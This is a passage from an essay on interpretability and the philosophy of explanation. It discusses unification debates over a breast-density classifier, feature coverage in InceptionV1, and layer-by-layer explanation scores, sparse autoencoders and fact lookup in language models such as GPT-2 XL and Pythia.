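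Multiplying the shares also hides how the coverage is distributed. A rough model that predicts 16% of the responses of every neuron gets the same score as a perfect model of 16% of the neurons. The perfect model is better for explaining how a neuron it covers works, but the rough one might be better for explaining how the whole area processes an image.

Finally, the formula omits Kvanvig's relationships between parts of a subject. A hundred separate descriptions of a hundred neurons could have the same coverage as one description of a family with a hundred rotated members. The single description provides more understanding, because a person can keep it in mind and see how the neurons are related.

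It might be better to test people directly. We could list changes to a picture or to the network's weights, ask someone to predict the results in outline, and report a separate score for each explanandum. Someone who knew only the early layers of InceptionV1 would presumably do well on questions about neuron 379 and badly on questions about labels. Strevens suggests a related way to measure how well a person understands a theory, by the proportion of the phenomena it could explain that the person can use it to explain. Either way, someone has to choose which questions or phenomena to count. If most of the questions were about curves, a score of 70% would be little evidence of how well the person understands dogs' heads. Coverage is still useful as a warning, since a low figure shows that much is left to explain.

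### Understanding the parts and understanding the whole

A person could also do well on questions about every separate part of a network without knowing how the parts work together. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make this complaint about much of the research on explaining AI, which they say follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, with different tools for different situations. LIME, for example, shows which features of an input mattered most for a classifier's decision by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier. This can help someone check the decision. But Kästner and Crook argue that such tools don't show how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, even when several are used separately.

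They recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy, and their main example is the work on InceptionV1. They credit Olah's team with making the first five layers intelligible, which is generous because the team missed many features. But they also want "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained network. By this standard, the work on InceptionV1 is piecemeal too, because even a perfect account of the first five layers would leave out how the rest of the network uses their output.

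The best reply uses another of their examples, in which researchers fooled the image model CLIP by sticking a written label on an object. CLIP classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. A tool like LIME could show that the label mattered but not why CLIP relied on it. The researchers then found neurons in CLIP's later layers that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This discovery made the mistake easy to explain and let people predict similar ones. They needed to understand only a few neurons to do this, not CLIP's entire structure.

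Kästner and Crook partly accept this point. Responding to the worry that large networks are too complex to explain, they write that researchers don't need to explain a model exhaustively and that fairly abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough.

The reply works better for explanations of later layers than of early ones. The neurons in CLIP were useful because they respond to the kinds of things the model has to classify. Curve neurons respond to features that are much less closely related to any label, so an equally good account of them doesn't help predict which photographs InceptionV1 will get wrong.

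It also doesn't fully answer Kästner and Crook's concern about safety. They ask us to imagine a system with similar weaknesses scanning for weapons at an airport. Its operators would want to know whether it could fail in a way nobody had thought of. They could learn about the risk from written labels by finding the neurons that respond to both words and pictures, but they still wouldn't know whether the rest of the network had other weaknesses.

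## A breast-scan classifier and the dispute over unification

Doctors who use a neural network may want to know how it could fail. One medical network has become the main example in a philosophical dispute about whether people can explain such systems at all. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained it to grade the density of breast tissue in mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The network is a ResNet-18, which has 17 convolutional layers and a final layer that produces a score for each grade.

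Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) report in *What is Interpretability?* that the researchers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 for training and 8,977 for testing. Radiologists sort breast tissue into four grades, from fatty to dense, and the network agreed with them on 77% of the test images. When it only had to classify the tissue as dense or not dense, it agreed on 87%. In the hospital's clinic, agreement was 90% for the four grades and 94% for the two-way classification.

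### Does complexity make a network unexplainable?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation of a phenomenon doesn't make the phenomenon less explainable, a claim they call the "indefeasibility thesis". The explanation may get worse, and people may stop understanding it, but it is still an explanation. Many writers on medical AI assume that a more accurate network has to be more complex, and that a more complex network is less explainable. Erasmus and colleagues reject the second assumption.

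They defend the thesis by going through four philosophical accounts of explanation. On Hempel's account, a fact x follows from laws L and observations E. Suppose we replace L with a longer list of more detailed laws that together imply it:

L + E → x

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) + E → x

The second argument is harder to understand, but x still follows from it. For example, one rule about magnets and iron can explain why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet, and so can detailed laws of force and friction. On Hempel's statistical account, an extra fact may raise or lower the probability of x, but the kind of inference stays the same. The other two accounts explain x by its causes or its mechanism, which still counts as a mechanism when it has more parts.

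Erasmus and colleagues would explain one woman's grade, using Hempel's account of explanation, by listing every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode her mammogram, and the rule that selects the grade with the highest score. Such a list is much like the computational trace of InceptionV1, which nobody could understand. Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody could understand their explanation either, because they think we can explain things we don't understand.

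In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez denies that such a list is an explanation in Hempel's sense. Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a description of a trained network is a long conjunction of particular facts about its weights. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the weights belong with the observations, and that the general premise is the rule for computing a unit's activation from its inputs. It's debatable whether that rule counts as a law.

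Páez also argues that nobody can check the weights, since many different settings would give an equivalent network. This objection seems mistaken, because anyone who has the network's file can read the weights that produced the grade, even if others might have produced the same one.

The indefeasibility thesis is less helpful for partial explanations than it may seem, because it concerns what happens when we add premises. An account of the early layers leaves premises out, so the woman's grade doesn't follow from it, just as the label "dog" didn't follow from the account of the curve neurons. We can therefore accept the thesis and still deny that such an account explains any grade.

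### What "partial" means in this dispute

If complex networks are explainable but hard to understand, people need a way to make the explanations clearer. Erasmus and colleagues call this interpretation, and define it as producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. They classify interpretations in three ways.

| Type of interpretation | How the new explanation relates to the old one | Example |
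|---|---|---|
| Total | The premises, the reasoning and the fact explained all differ | Replacing an obscure variable v with "white tissue on the scan" throughout |
| Partial | The fact explained stays the same | A shorter proof from the same premises |
| Global | It covers the network's behaviour in general | A decision tree that imitates the whole network |
| Local | It covers only some of the cases | The pixels that mattered most for one mammogram |
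| Approximative | It uses a simpler function with similar outputs | A linear formula that works for images close to this one |
| Isomorphic | It puts the same structure into a more familiar form | A decision tree that matches the network almost exactly |

Their example of a local interpretation is a network that computes the absolute value |x|. To explain its outputs for positive numbers only, we can replace |x| with x, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. For approximation, they measure the gap between the network f and a simpler function g by summing (f(x) − g(x))² over the inputs. A small decision tree is easy to read but leaves a large gap, while a tree that closely imitates a useful network tends to be so large that it may be no easier to understand than the network.

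A partial interpretation explains the same fact again with different premises or different reasoning, and it can include every layer of the network. An account that stops after the first layer isn't partial in this sense, because it explains the first layer's activations and not the grade. At best it is a total interpretation. Erasmus and colleagues say that a total interpretation helps us understand the original fact only if the two explanations are suitably related, for example if one approximates the other, but the first layer's activations don't approximate a grade.

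Suppose instead that we keep the full list of weights but replace the first layer's weights with a short formula that nearly reproduces them. The list still explains the grade, so this is a partial, approximative interpretation. How much it improves the explanation depends on how much shorter the whole list becomes.

### Kitcher's account of unification

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought science explains by deriving many facts with "the same patterns of derivation again and again", which leaves fewer kinds of facts that we simply have to accept. Erasmus and colleagues left his account out. Prasetya argues in a 2022 reply, *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, that Kitcher's account makes their thesis false.

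Kitcher's basic unit is the argument pattern. It is built from sentences in which letters replace some of the words, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". (An organism is homozygous for a version of a gene if it has two copies of that version.) Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter. For example, A must be replaced by the name of a version of a gene. A schematic argument is a sequence of these sentences, and a classification identifies which are premises and which follow from others. Replacing all the letters produces an ordinary derivation of a particular fact.

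A set of patterns unifies more if it leads to a wider range of conclusions and if it contains fewer patterns. Kitcher also wanted the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they strictly limit what can replace the letters in them. Otherwise a single pattern could cover everything. For example, "All F are G, and a is F, so a is G" works for any subject, so the arguments that fit it have almost nothing in common.

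Newtonian mechanics does well on all three counts. A few laws let us derive the paths of planets, the flight of cannonballs and the rise of the tides, and only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities can replace the letters. Kitcher gave no exact measure of stringency and admitted that there may be no definite way to weigh it against the number of patterns and the range of conclusions.

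### Are the weights too many premises?

Prasetya applies these standards to the breast classifier. He finds it stringent enough, since only the numbers that encode an image's pixels can replace the letters in the first layer. But its conclusions cover a narrow range, since they are all about breast tissue. Its premises are the weights of all the nodes and connections, and with 17 convolutional layers it has a huge number of them. He concludes that the network doesn't give us unifying explanations unless someone can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles.

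This argument combines two questions. When Prasetya says that the conclusions cover only breast tissue, he treats the network as a theory, like Newton's, and asks what it explains. When he counts the weights, he asks what explains the network's outputs. Only the second question bears on the work of Erasmus and colleagues, who wanted to explain why the network gives a particular grade. A network that covers a wide range of subjects could still have outputs that nobody can derive from a few principles, and one that does a single narrow task could work in a way that takes only a page to describe.

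When the goal is to explain the network, the relevant conclusions are facts about it, such as the grade it gives each possible mammogram, the mistakes it makes, and what happens when someone changes a weight. There are many such facts, although most are of the same kind. The charge of narrowness is therefore weaker than it looks, and Prasetya's case depends mainly on the number of premises.

Even there, his way of counting is open to question, because Kitcher counted patterns, not premises. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws needs the mass, position and velocity of every planet, but we don't count each number as a new pattern. Similarly, we could derive most of the network's activations with a single pattern that combines the usual rule for computing a unit's activation from its weighted inputs with an instruction to look up each weight in the network's file. By this count, the explanation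 is as economical as Newton's.

However, the pattern isn't stringent. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function if we choose the weights freely, so the pattern alone rules out very little. Newton's laws are more stringent, since they don't allow one body to orbit another in a square, whatever masses we give them. We can make the network pattern stringent by fixing the weights, but then it includes millions of specific numbers again. Prasetya's objection therefore survives, though it is about a trade-off between a short, loose pattern and a stringent, extremely long one.

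### Is a less unifying explanation still an explanation?

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, accept that a description of a complex network may unify very little, but reply that it is still an explanation, even if an unimpressive one. All of Kitcher's derivations are deductive arguments, and Prasetya had agreed that complexity doesn't spoil those. Adding detail to a derivation may remove it from the set that best unifies our beliefs. The detailed derivation would still belong to a set that unifies them to some extent, and Erasmus and Brunet think this is enough.

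The reply counts too many derivations as explanations, because Kitcher used unification to reject some derivations completely. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher's reason was that this derivation belongs to a set that unifies our beliefs less well than our usual explanations of how objects come to have their sizes. If belonging to a less unifying set were enough for a derivation to explain something, the shadow would explain the height.

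A narrower version of the reply works better. We have a more unifying way to explain the height of a flagpole, but nobody has one for the breast classifier's grades. The best set of derivations also has to cover as many phenomena as possible, so there is some reason to include the list of weights. On this view, the list explains the grade for now, but would stop doing so if researchers found a shorter explanation.

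Erasmus and Brunet also argue that Kitcher's account assesses whole theories rather than single explanations, and that neural network research has unifying theories of a kind. Researchers train many different networks with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, and can approximate many networks with decision trees. They have also trained the ResNet-18 design both to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and to grade mammograms.

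However, using the same method on many networks does not give them a shared explanation. If researchers applied it to a hundred networks and got a hundred unrelated trees, only their procedure would be unified. Erasmus and Brunet's argument would be stronger if the same accounts of features and circuits applied to many networks.

### How much does explaining the first layer save?

Prasetya left open the possibility that a few principles could replace the weights. Something like this is often possible for the early layers of image classifiers. The following illustrative calculation uses the standard ResNet-18 for colour photographs, not the breast classifier's weights, which nobody in this dispute examined.

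The first layer has 64 filters, each a grid of seven by seven positions with three colour channels:

64 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 9,408 weights

Suppose that every filter detects an edge and treats the three colours alike. A standard formula for the weight at position (x, y) is then

w(x, y) = A · exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + ψ)

where u and v are distances from the filter's centre, measured across the edge and along it. The formula describes a patch of stripes that fades out from the centre. It needs eight numbers for each filter: the strength A, two coordinates for the centre, the angle of the edge, the size σ, the elongation γ, the width of the stripes λ, and their phase ψ, which determines which side is dark. For the whole layer, that makes

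64 × 8 = 512 numbers

So the description of the first layer is about 18 times shorter. It is also close to Kitcher's ideal, because it applies one strict pattern 64 times. Some real filters respond to colour and none fits the formula perfectly, but the description would still be much shorter.

For the explanation of a grade, the saving is tiny. The standard ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, so the first layer holds

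9,408 / 11,700,000 ≈ 0.08%

Replacing the first layer's weights with the formula unifies that layer but removes only 8,896 numbers. About 11,691,000 remain, and with them nearly all of the premises.

Even if every layer allowed the same 18-fold saving, the explanation would need over 600,000 numbers. Most of these would describe the last four convolutional layers, which contain about 8.3 million weights, or roughly 70% of the total, because they connect many more features to each other. A researcher who wants to shorten the explanation of a grade therefore has to find regularities in those layers.

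The 0.08% is the share of the list that we can shorten by explaining the first layer's 64 filters, which is what matters for Prasetya's objection. It doesn't measure the layer's importance to the classifier. Everything the later layers receive has passed through those filters, so damaging them could ruin every grade.

### Do other networks learn the same features?

The formula would unify more if it also described the first layers of other networks, and it seems to. Image classifiers with different designs commonly learn edge filters in their first layer. Olah's team found similar curve detectors in four networks, including InceptionV1 and a ResNet.

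In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how far into a network the similarity extends. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained new later layers on B. If the copied features were general, this hybrid network would do as well as one trained entirely on B.

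Copying the first two layers barely reduced accuracy, but it fell as the researchers copied more layers. The drop was larger when one half contained natural things and the other man-made ones, as we would expect if later features are more specific to their categories.

Part of the drop had a different cause. Accuracy also fell when the researchers copied network B's layers up to a point near the middle and retrained the rest on B's categories. Unsuitable features can't explain this fall, because the copied layers had been trained on the same categories. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle had adapted to each other during training, and that the new later layers failed to relearn how to work with the copied ones. In the last few layers, most of the loss came from features that were specific to their original categories.

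This experiment shows that early features from one network are useful to another, not that the second network would have learned the same ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared the activations directly in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They showed the same images to two networks and recorded the activations of one layer from each in the tables X and Y, with one row per image. After subtracting each column's average, they computed

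similarity = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if both layers treat the same pairs of images as similar, and 0 if there's no relation. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, it almost always matched each layer with its counterpart. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on two different collections of images, they found similar activations in the early layers but not in the later ones.

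Two layers can have a high score without having the same features. The score stays the same if we rotate one layer's activations, mixing all its units. In Bau's experiment with AlexNet, a rotation like this removed most of the detectors that people could name. Two layers could therefore score 1 even though a unit-by-unit description of one would be useless for the other.

Whether a layer resembles its counterparts in other networks depends partly on the network's size, not just on how early or late the layer is. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that networks that are very large for their training data develop long runs of layers with nearly identical activations. These runs differed from one trained network to the next, while layers outside them were often similar even in networks of different sizes.

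*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than weaker models did. If this trend continues, differences between networks may shrink as the networks improve, perhaps in later layers too. But the paper measured similarity by which images each model places close together, and models could place the same images close together through different computations.

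The evidence that one explanation can apply to many networks is therefore strongest for the first layers of image classifiers. Erasmus and Brunet can point to real unification there, although those layers have the fewest weights in the network.

### When networks become unified

Prasetya and his opponents mostly discuss neural networks as if they were all alike. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, asks instead when a network organises its computation around a few general principles. He compares two students preparing for an arithmetic test, one who memorises hundreds of sums and one who learns a procedure that works for any pair of numbers. Networks can resemble either student, but Freeborn argues that they usually resemble the one who memorises.

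Freeborn is describing how a network works inside, while Kitcher described the arguments people use to explain things. The two are related, because if a network uses one procedure for every input, people who discover it can derive all the outputs with one pattern. If the network uses many unrelated procedures, an accurate explanation has to list them. Freeborn says the analogy with Kitcher isn't exact.

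He gives three reasons why patchwork is the default. One is that large networks have enough capacity to fit different parts of their data separately. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that they can even memorise completely random labels.

Training also finds a patchwork more easily than a single rule. It makes small adjustments that reduce errors, and these can produce something that works for some examples well before they produce a rule that covers them all. This may be why classifiers often rely on shortcuts, such as an object's texture or background instead of its shape.

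Finally, patchwork is stable because the training objective does little to reorganise a network that already fits its training data well. A collection of special cases that gets every example right scores as well as a general rule.

According to Freeborn, two conditions can overcome this default. Something must push the network towards simpler solutions, as weight decay does by penalising large weights during training. The task must also have a simple regularity that the network can represent. A small network trained on modular addition met both conditions and switched from memorising examples to using a general method.

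*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes another case in which a system's design largely determined how unified it was. Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured some real patterns, including the planet's apparent backward loops, but had no representation of an orbit. The other could only adjust a few properties of an elliptical orbit. Its estimates of the eccentricity (0.096, compared with the modern value of 0.093) and the period (about 687 days) were both close. The second system is much more unified, but mainly because Freeborn had built Kepler's assumptions into it.

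Freeborn borrows a test for unification from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. Evidence for one part of a unified theory also supports the other parts, while each part of what Votsis calls a "monstrous" theory has only its own evidence. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 are an example of unification. Someone who has explained one has good reason to expect rotated copies of it, so the account of one supports the accounts of the rest. An explanation of how a network recognises dogs' heads gives much less support to any particular account of how it recognises teapots.

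It is less clear how common patchwork is. Part of Freeborn's argument is that a ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. But networks that have learned something general do this too. He trained a small network on points in and around a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and it built the surface from flat pieces. The surface still had exactly one hole, although no single training point contained that information. We can't infer from the flat pieces alone that a network treats its cases separately.

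Freeborn's claims concern whole networks, so we have to infer what they imply for later layers. Weight decay is unlikely to explain the difference between early and later layers, because engineers usually apply it throughout a network. Regularities in the task are a more likely explanation. Edges look much the same in photographs of dogs and of teapots, so a small set of filters can serve every label. The features that distinguish a beagle from a basset hound have no comparable similarity to those that distinguish a cup from a bowl. If Freeborn is right, we should expect more patchwork in the layers that deal with such distinctions.

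If the later layers are a patchwork, they would be harder to explain even with perfect tools. Each piece would need its own explanation, and success with some pieces would be poor evidence about the others. We couldn't assume that the rest of InceptionV1's later neurons work like the ones Olah's team understood.

But depth alone doesn't make a layer a patchwork. Breast density may depend largely on how much white tissue a mammogram shows, which is a much simpler pattern than those that distinguish a hundred dog breeds. The breast classifier's later layers could therefore be more unified than InceptionV1's, and researchers might be able to explain millions of weights with a short account of how the network estimates the amount of white tissue. The network may instead have learned a collection of shortcuts that happen to work on the hospital's scans. Its agreement with radiologists on 77% of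 the test images is compatible with either possibility, so researchers would have to examine the later layers to find out.

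## Language models: how well explanations work at each depth

Nobody in the dispute over the breast classifier examined its later layers, but researchers have studied several language models layer by layer, partly because they found ways to write and test descriptions of neurons automatically. In OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019), the descriptions get worse with depth, much as Olah's coverage of InceptionV1 did. But in Pythia 2.8B, a team spent months on a few early layers without working out how they compute their result, and had less trouble describing what later layers do with it.

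### Scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with the neuron's activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another copy of GPT-4 then received only the description and some other text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

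score = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (sₜ − s̄)² )

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Suppose that a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 4 and 0, where the 8 is on an apostrophe and the 4 is on a comma. The description mentions only apostrophes, so GPT-4 predicts 10 for the apostrophe and 0 for everything else. The score is then

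60 / √(56 × 83.3) ≈ 0.88

So a description can score well even if it misses something that activates the neuron half as strongly as its main stimulus.

Few descriptions in GPT-2 XL did nearly that well. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores were generally low and fell with depth. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, and predictions with that correlation account for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.147² ≈ 0.02). Layer 10 is in the first quarter of the network's 48 layers, so even some fairly early neurons are hard to describe.

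Atkinson and Feucht report that scores also got worse in later layers of BERT, an older language model, under a different scoring method. A language model wrote new texts to match each description, rather than predicting activations, and the researchers measured how much more these texts activated the feature than unrelated texts did. The decline therefore doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-2 XL or to scoring by correlation.

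### What a low score can mean

A neuron may get a low score because a single neuron is the wrong thing to describe. Bills and colleagues tested this in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. They started with random directions in the layer's activations and alternated between writing a description of a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons.

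So the layer contains directions that people can describe, even though few of its neurons line up with them. But the procedure selected these directions for being easy to describe, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses them or that together they would explain most of what the layer does.

These descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and a description of its inputs wouldn't show which. This limitation probably matters more near the output, where a neuron's effect on the next word may be simple even if the texts that activate it are varied.

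Bills and colleagues also had a way to test whether a description captures a neuron's effects. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. They compared this with the change when the neuron was stuck at its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the average activation)

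A perfect description scores 1, and a description no more useful than the average scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

High correlations may still be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active for all and only the texts that fit their descriptions, and whether they had the effects expected of neurons that represent the concepts described. Even the descriptions GPT-4 scored highest had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind. A description with a score of 0.8 is therefore a useful summary of a GPT-2 XL neuron's strongest activations, but we can't assume that it explains what the neuron contributes to the output.

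### Sparse autoencoders from layer to layer

Sparse autoencoders offered a way to choose better directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained them on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, and scored the features in much the same way. GPT-4 described each feature based on five text fragments that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random.

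They list the first five features from layer 1 in the dictionary's arbitrary order, so these aren't handpicked successes.

| GPT-4's description, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, less strongly, names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

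The average is about 0.31. The descriptions alone give no reason to trust the one about actions less than the one about legal terms, but predictions based on it were slightly worse than useless.

Cunningham and colleagues compared these features with directions chosen by simpler methods, such as random selection or independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are far from a bell curve. The autoencoder features scored much better in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA directions, and in layer 5, the final layer, they were hardly better than the alternatives.

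Cunningham and colleagues thought the autoencoders might work less well in later layers, but they also suggested that the scoring might be the problem. Later features build on earlier ones, so they may be more complex, and describing what activates them may be less useful than describing how they affect the output.

A feature in layer 5 illustrates this. When the researchers passed its direction through the unembedding, the tokens with the highest scores were all versions of a closing parenthesis. They then removed features from the previous layer one at a time to see which ones had activated it, and repeated this further back. The earlier features responded to various things that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms. Someone who saw only the texts that activate the layer 5 feature might find them a strange mixture, but its effect on the output takes a few words to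 describe. (Researchers later traced the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers in a related way, with attribution graphs.)

When Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on MLP layers instead of the residual stream, many features never became active on any text. A dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons could therefore have fewer usable features than neurons. A larger fraction of the dictionary stayed active in early MLP layers. The researchers treated the inactive features as a fault in their training method that they hoped to fix, so the result is weak evidence that later MLP layers lack describable features.

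The scores also leave out whatever the dictionary fails to capture, so a layer's features could have a high average score even if much of the layer remains unexplained. In layer 2 of Pythia-70M, replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

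### Newer dictionaries, and doubts about the scores

Researchers can now compare layers in much larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has almost 400 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. It also provides skip-transcoders, which use a sparse dictionary to approximate what a layer computes from its input, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs the activations. Researchers can use transcoders to study how one set of features produces another at any depth.

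Comparing layers still requires a reliable score, and recent work casts doubt on the usual ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from a transformer with random weights can look as interpretable as features from a trained one. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the text it receives. One of its features might respond mostly to words that begin with W simply because those tokens have similar effects on its activations.

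High scores in early layers are especially hard to interpret. The residual stream at the start of a transformer contains little except the identity of the current token, and descriptions such as "words that begin with W" refer to that token. Such a description may be correct but reflect the text more than anything the model learned to compute.

The scores also depend on how researchers write and test the descriptions, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that these choices account for most of the variance. We therefore can't tell whether explanations have improved by comparing a 2023 score for Pythia-70M with a 2026 score for a Gemma model. Comparing an early layer with a later one is more reliable if researchers used the same procedure for both, although that procedure might suit one layer better.

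It's less clear than it was in 2023 how much sparse autoencoders help. One can think of each MLP neuron as a memory with a "key", the input pattern that activates it, and a "value", the vector it adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn, in models including Gemma 2, and finds the dictionaries only slightly more interpretable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

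### An early lookup that resisted explanation

These scores all measure how well people or models can describe individual neurons or features. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain a whole computation in the early layers of a language model, Pythia 2.8B. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and studied how it arrives at "basketball". The prompts covered 1,500 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football.

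The model can't rely on the token "Jordan" alone, because it also occurs in the names of people who play other sports or none. It needs to combine the tokens of a name before it can retrieve facts about the person. Nanda and colleagues found that it does this in stages:

1. Attention layers 0 and 1 bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" and add it to what is already there.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation of the athlete.
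3. After layer 6, a linear classifier can read the sport from the activations at "Jordan".
4. In the middle and later layers, attention heads at the final "of" retrieve the sport from the position of "Jordan" and raise the score of the right answer.

To check that they had found the lookup, the team removed the other attention and MLP layers that process the name, and replaced the rest of the network with a linear classifier that chose between the three sports. This simplified model was right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. The lookup therefore takes place largely in MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 10,000 neurons each and are in roughly the first fifth of Pythia 2.8B's 32 layers.

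The team then tried to explain how those neurons turn a name into a sport. One simple possibility was that individual neurons recognise a full name and directly raise the score for that person's sport. Such a neuron should respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together much more than we would expect from its responses to each name separately. If n is the neuron's value, we can measure this as

n(Michael Jordan) − n(Michael Smith) − n(Keith Jordan) + n(Keith Smith)

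A neuron that only adds 2 for "Michael" and 3 for "Jordan" gives 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0. For a neuron that responds only to the combination, the result is positive.

Nanda and colleagues found that the neurons that feed the classifier directly responded to combinations. But much of this effect was already present in their inputs, before they applied their nonlinearity, so earlier neurons must have computed part of it. Breaking the connections between the MLP layers also damaged the lookup. This counts against the idea that each layer independently does the same simple lookup and the results add up.

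A second hypothesis took these intermediate steps into account. The first few MLP layers might "hash" the name by giving each combination of names its own direction, regardless of any facts about the person. Later layers would then look up the sport for that direction. If the hash contained no information about sports, a classifier trained on layers 2 to 4 should do no better than chance on athletes outside its training data.

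The classifier's accuracy rose steadily through these layers and was somewhat better than chance even on the token embeddings. The team is fairly confident that hashing and lookup are not strictly separate. The layers might partly hash the name and partly record the sport, but the team found this weaker hypothesis very hard to confirm or refute.

They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. They knew the entire dataset and could make as much data as they liked, but these networks were no easier to interpret. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team essentially gave up on explaining the lookup neuron by neuron.

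The researchers think the reason may be that there's hardly any rule to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball tells us almost nothing about whether George Brett plays baseball. If the three sports were equally common and names gave no hints, a list of 1,500 answers would need at least

1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,377 bits

however cleverly someone wrote it. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 allow a short description because one pattern covers a whole family of them, but here every athlete needs a separate entry. It would be possible to store the entries readably, with one neuron for each athlete. That would use neurons inefficiently, though, and nothing in training favours an arrangement that people can read.

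This explanation is plausible, but the team's failure doesn't prove it. They studied 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons in total, so many accounts of what the neurons do remained possible. They also don't rule out that another approach would work. They hadn't tried sparse autoencoders, which they expected to find features such as "first name is Michael" and "plays basketball", but not to show how the weights produce the second from the first.

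In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say that the mechanisms behind fact storage are still unclear, and they construct MLPs that store facts instead of trying to decipher trained ones. Unlike the handmade curve detectors, these MLPs aren't based on a description of trained neurons, so Pythia 2.8B might store its facts differently.

### What the later layers retrieve

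The team could say, without knowing how the lookup works, that it produces a vector from which a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport. That alone doesn't show that Pythia 2.8B uses the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against assuming that a network uses whatever researchers can decode from it, since models sometimes represent properties of a text that don't affect their behaviour.

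In this case there is evidence that later layers use the sport, because their attention heads move it from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt. They do so even when the prompt asks for something else, which makes sense if the heads contribute facts about a person regardless of the question and other components favour answers of the right kind.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a more general version of this pattern. For a prompt such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", several independent mechanisms add to the scores of possible answers, and their contributions coincide on the correct one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one mechanism adds 2 points to anything associated with the Colosseum and another adds 2 points to the names of countries:

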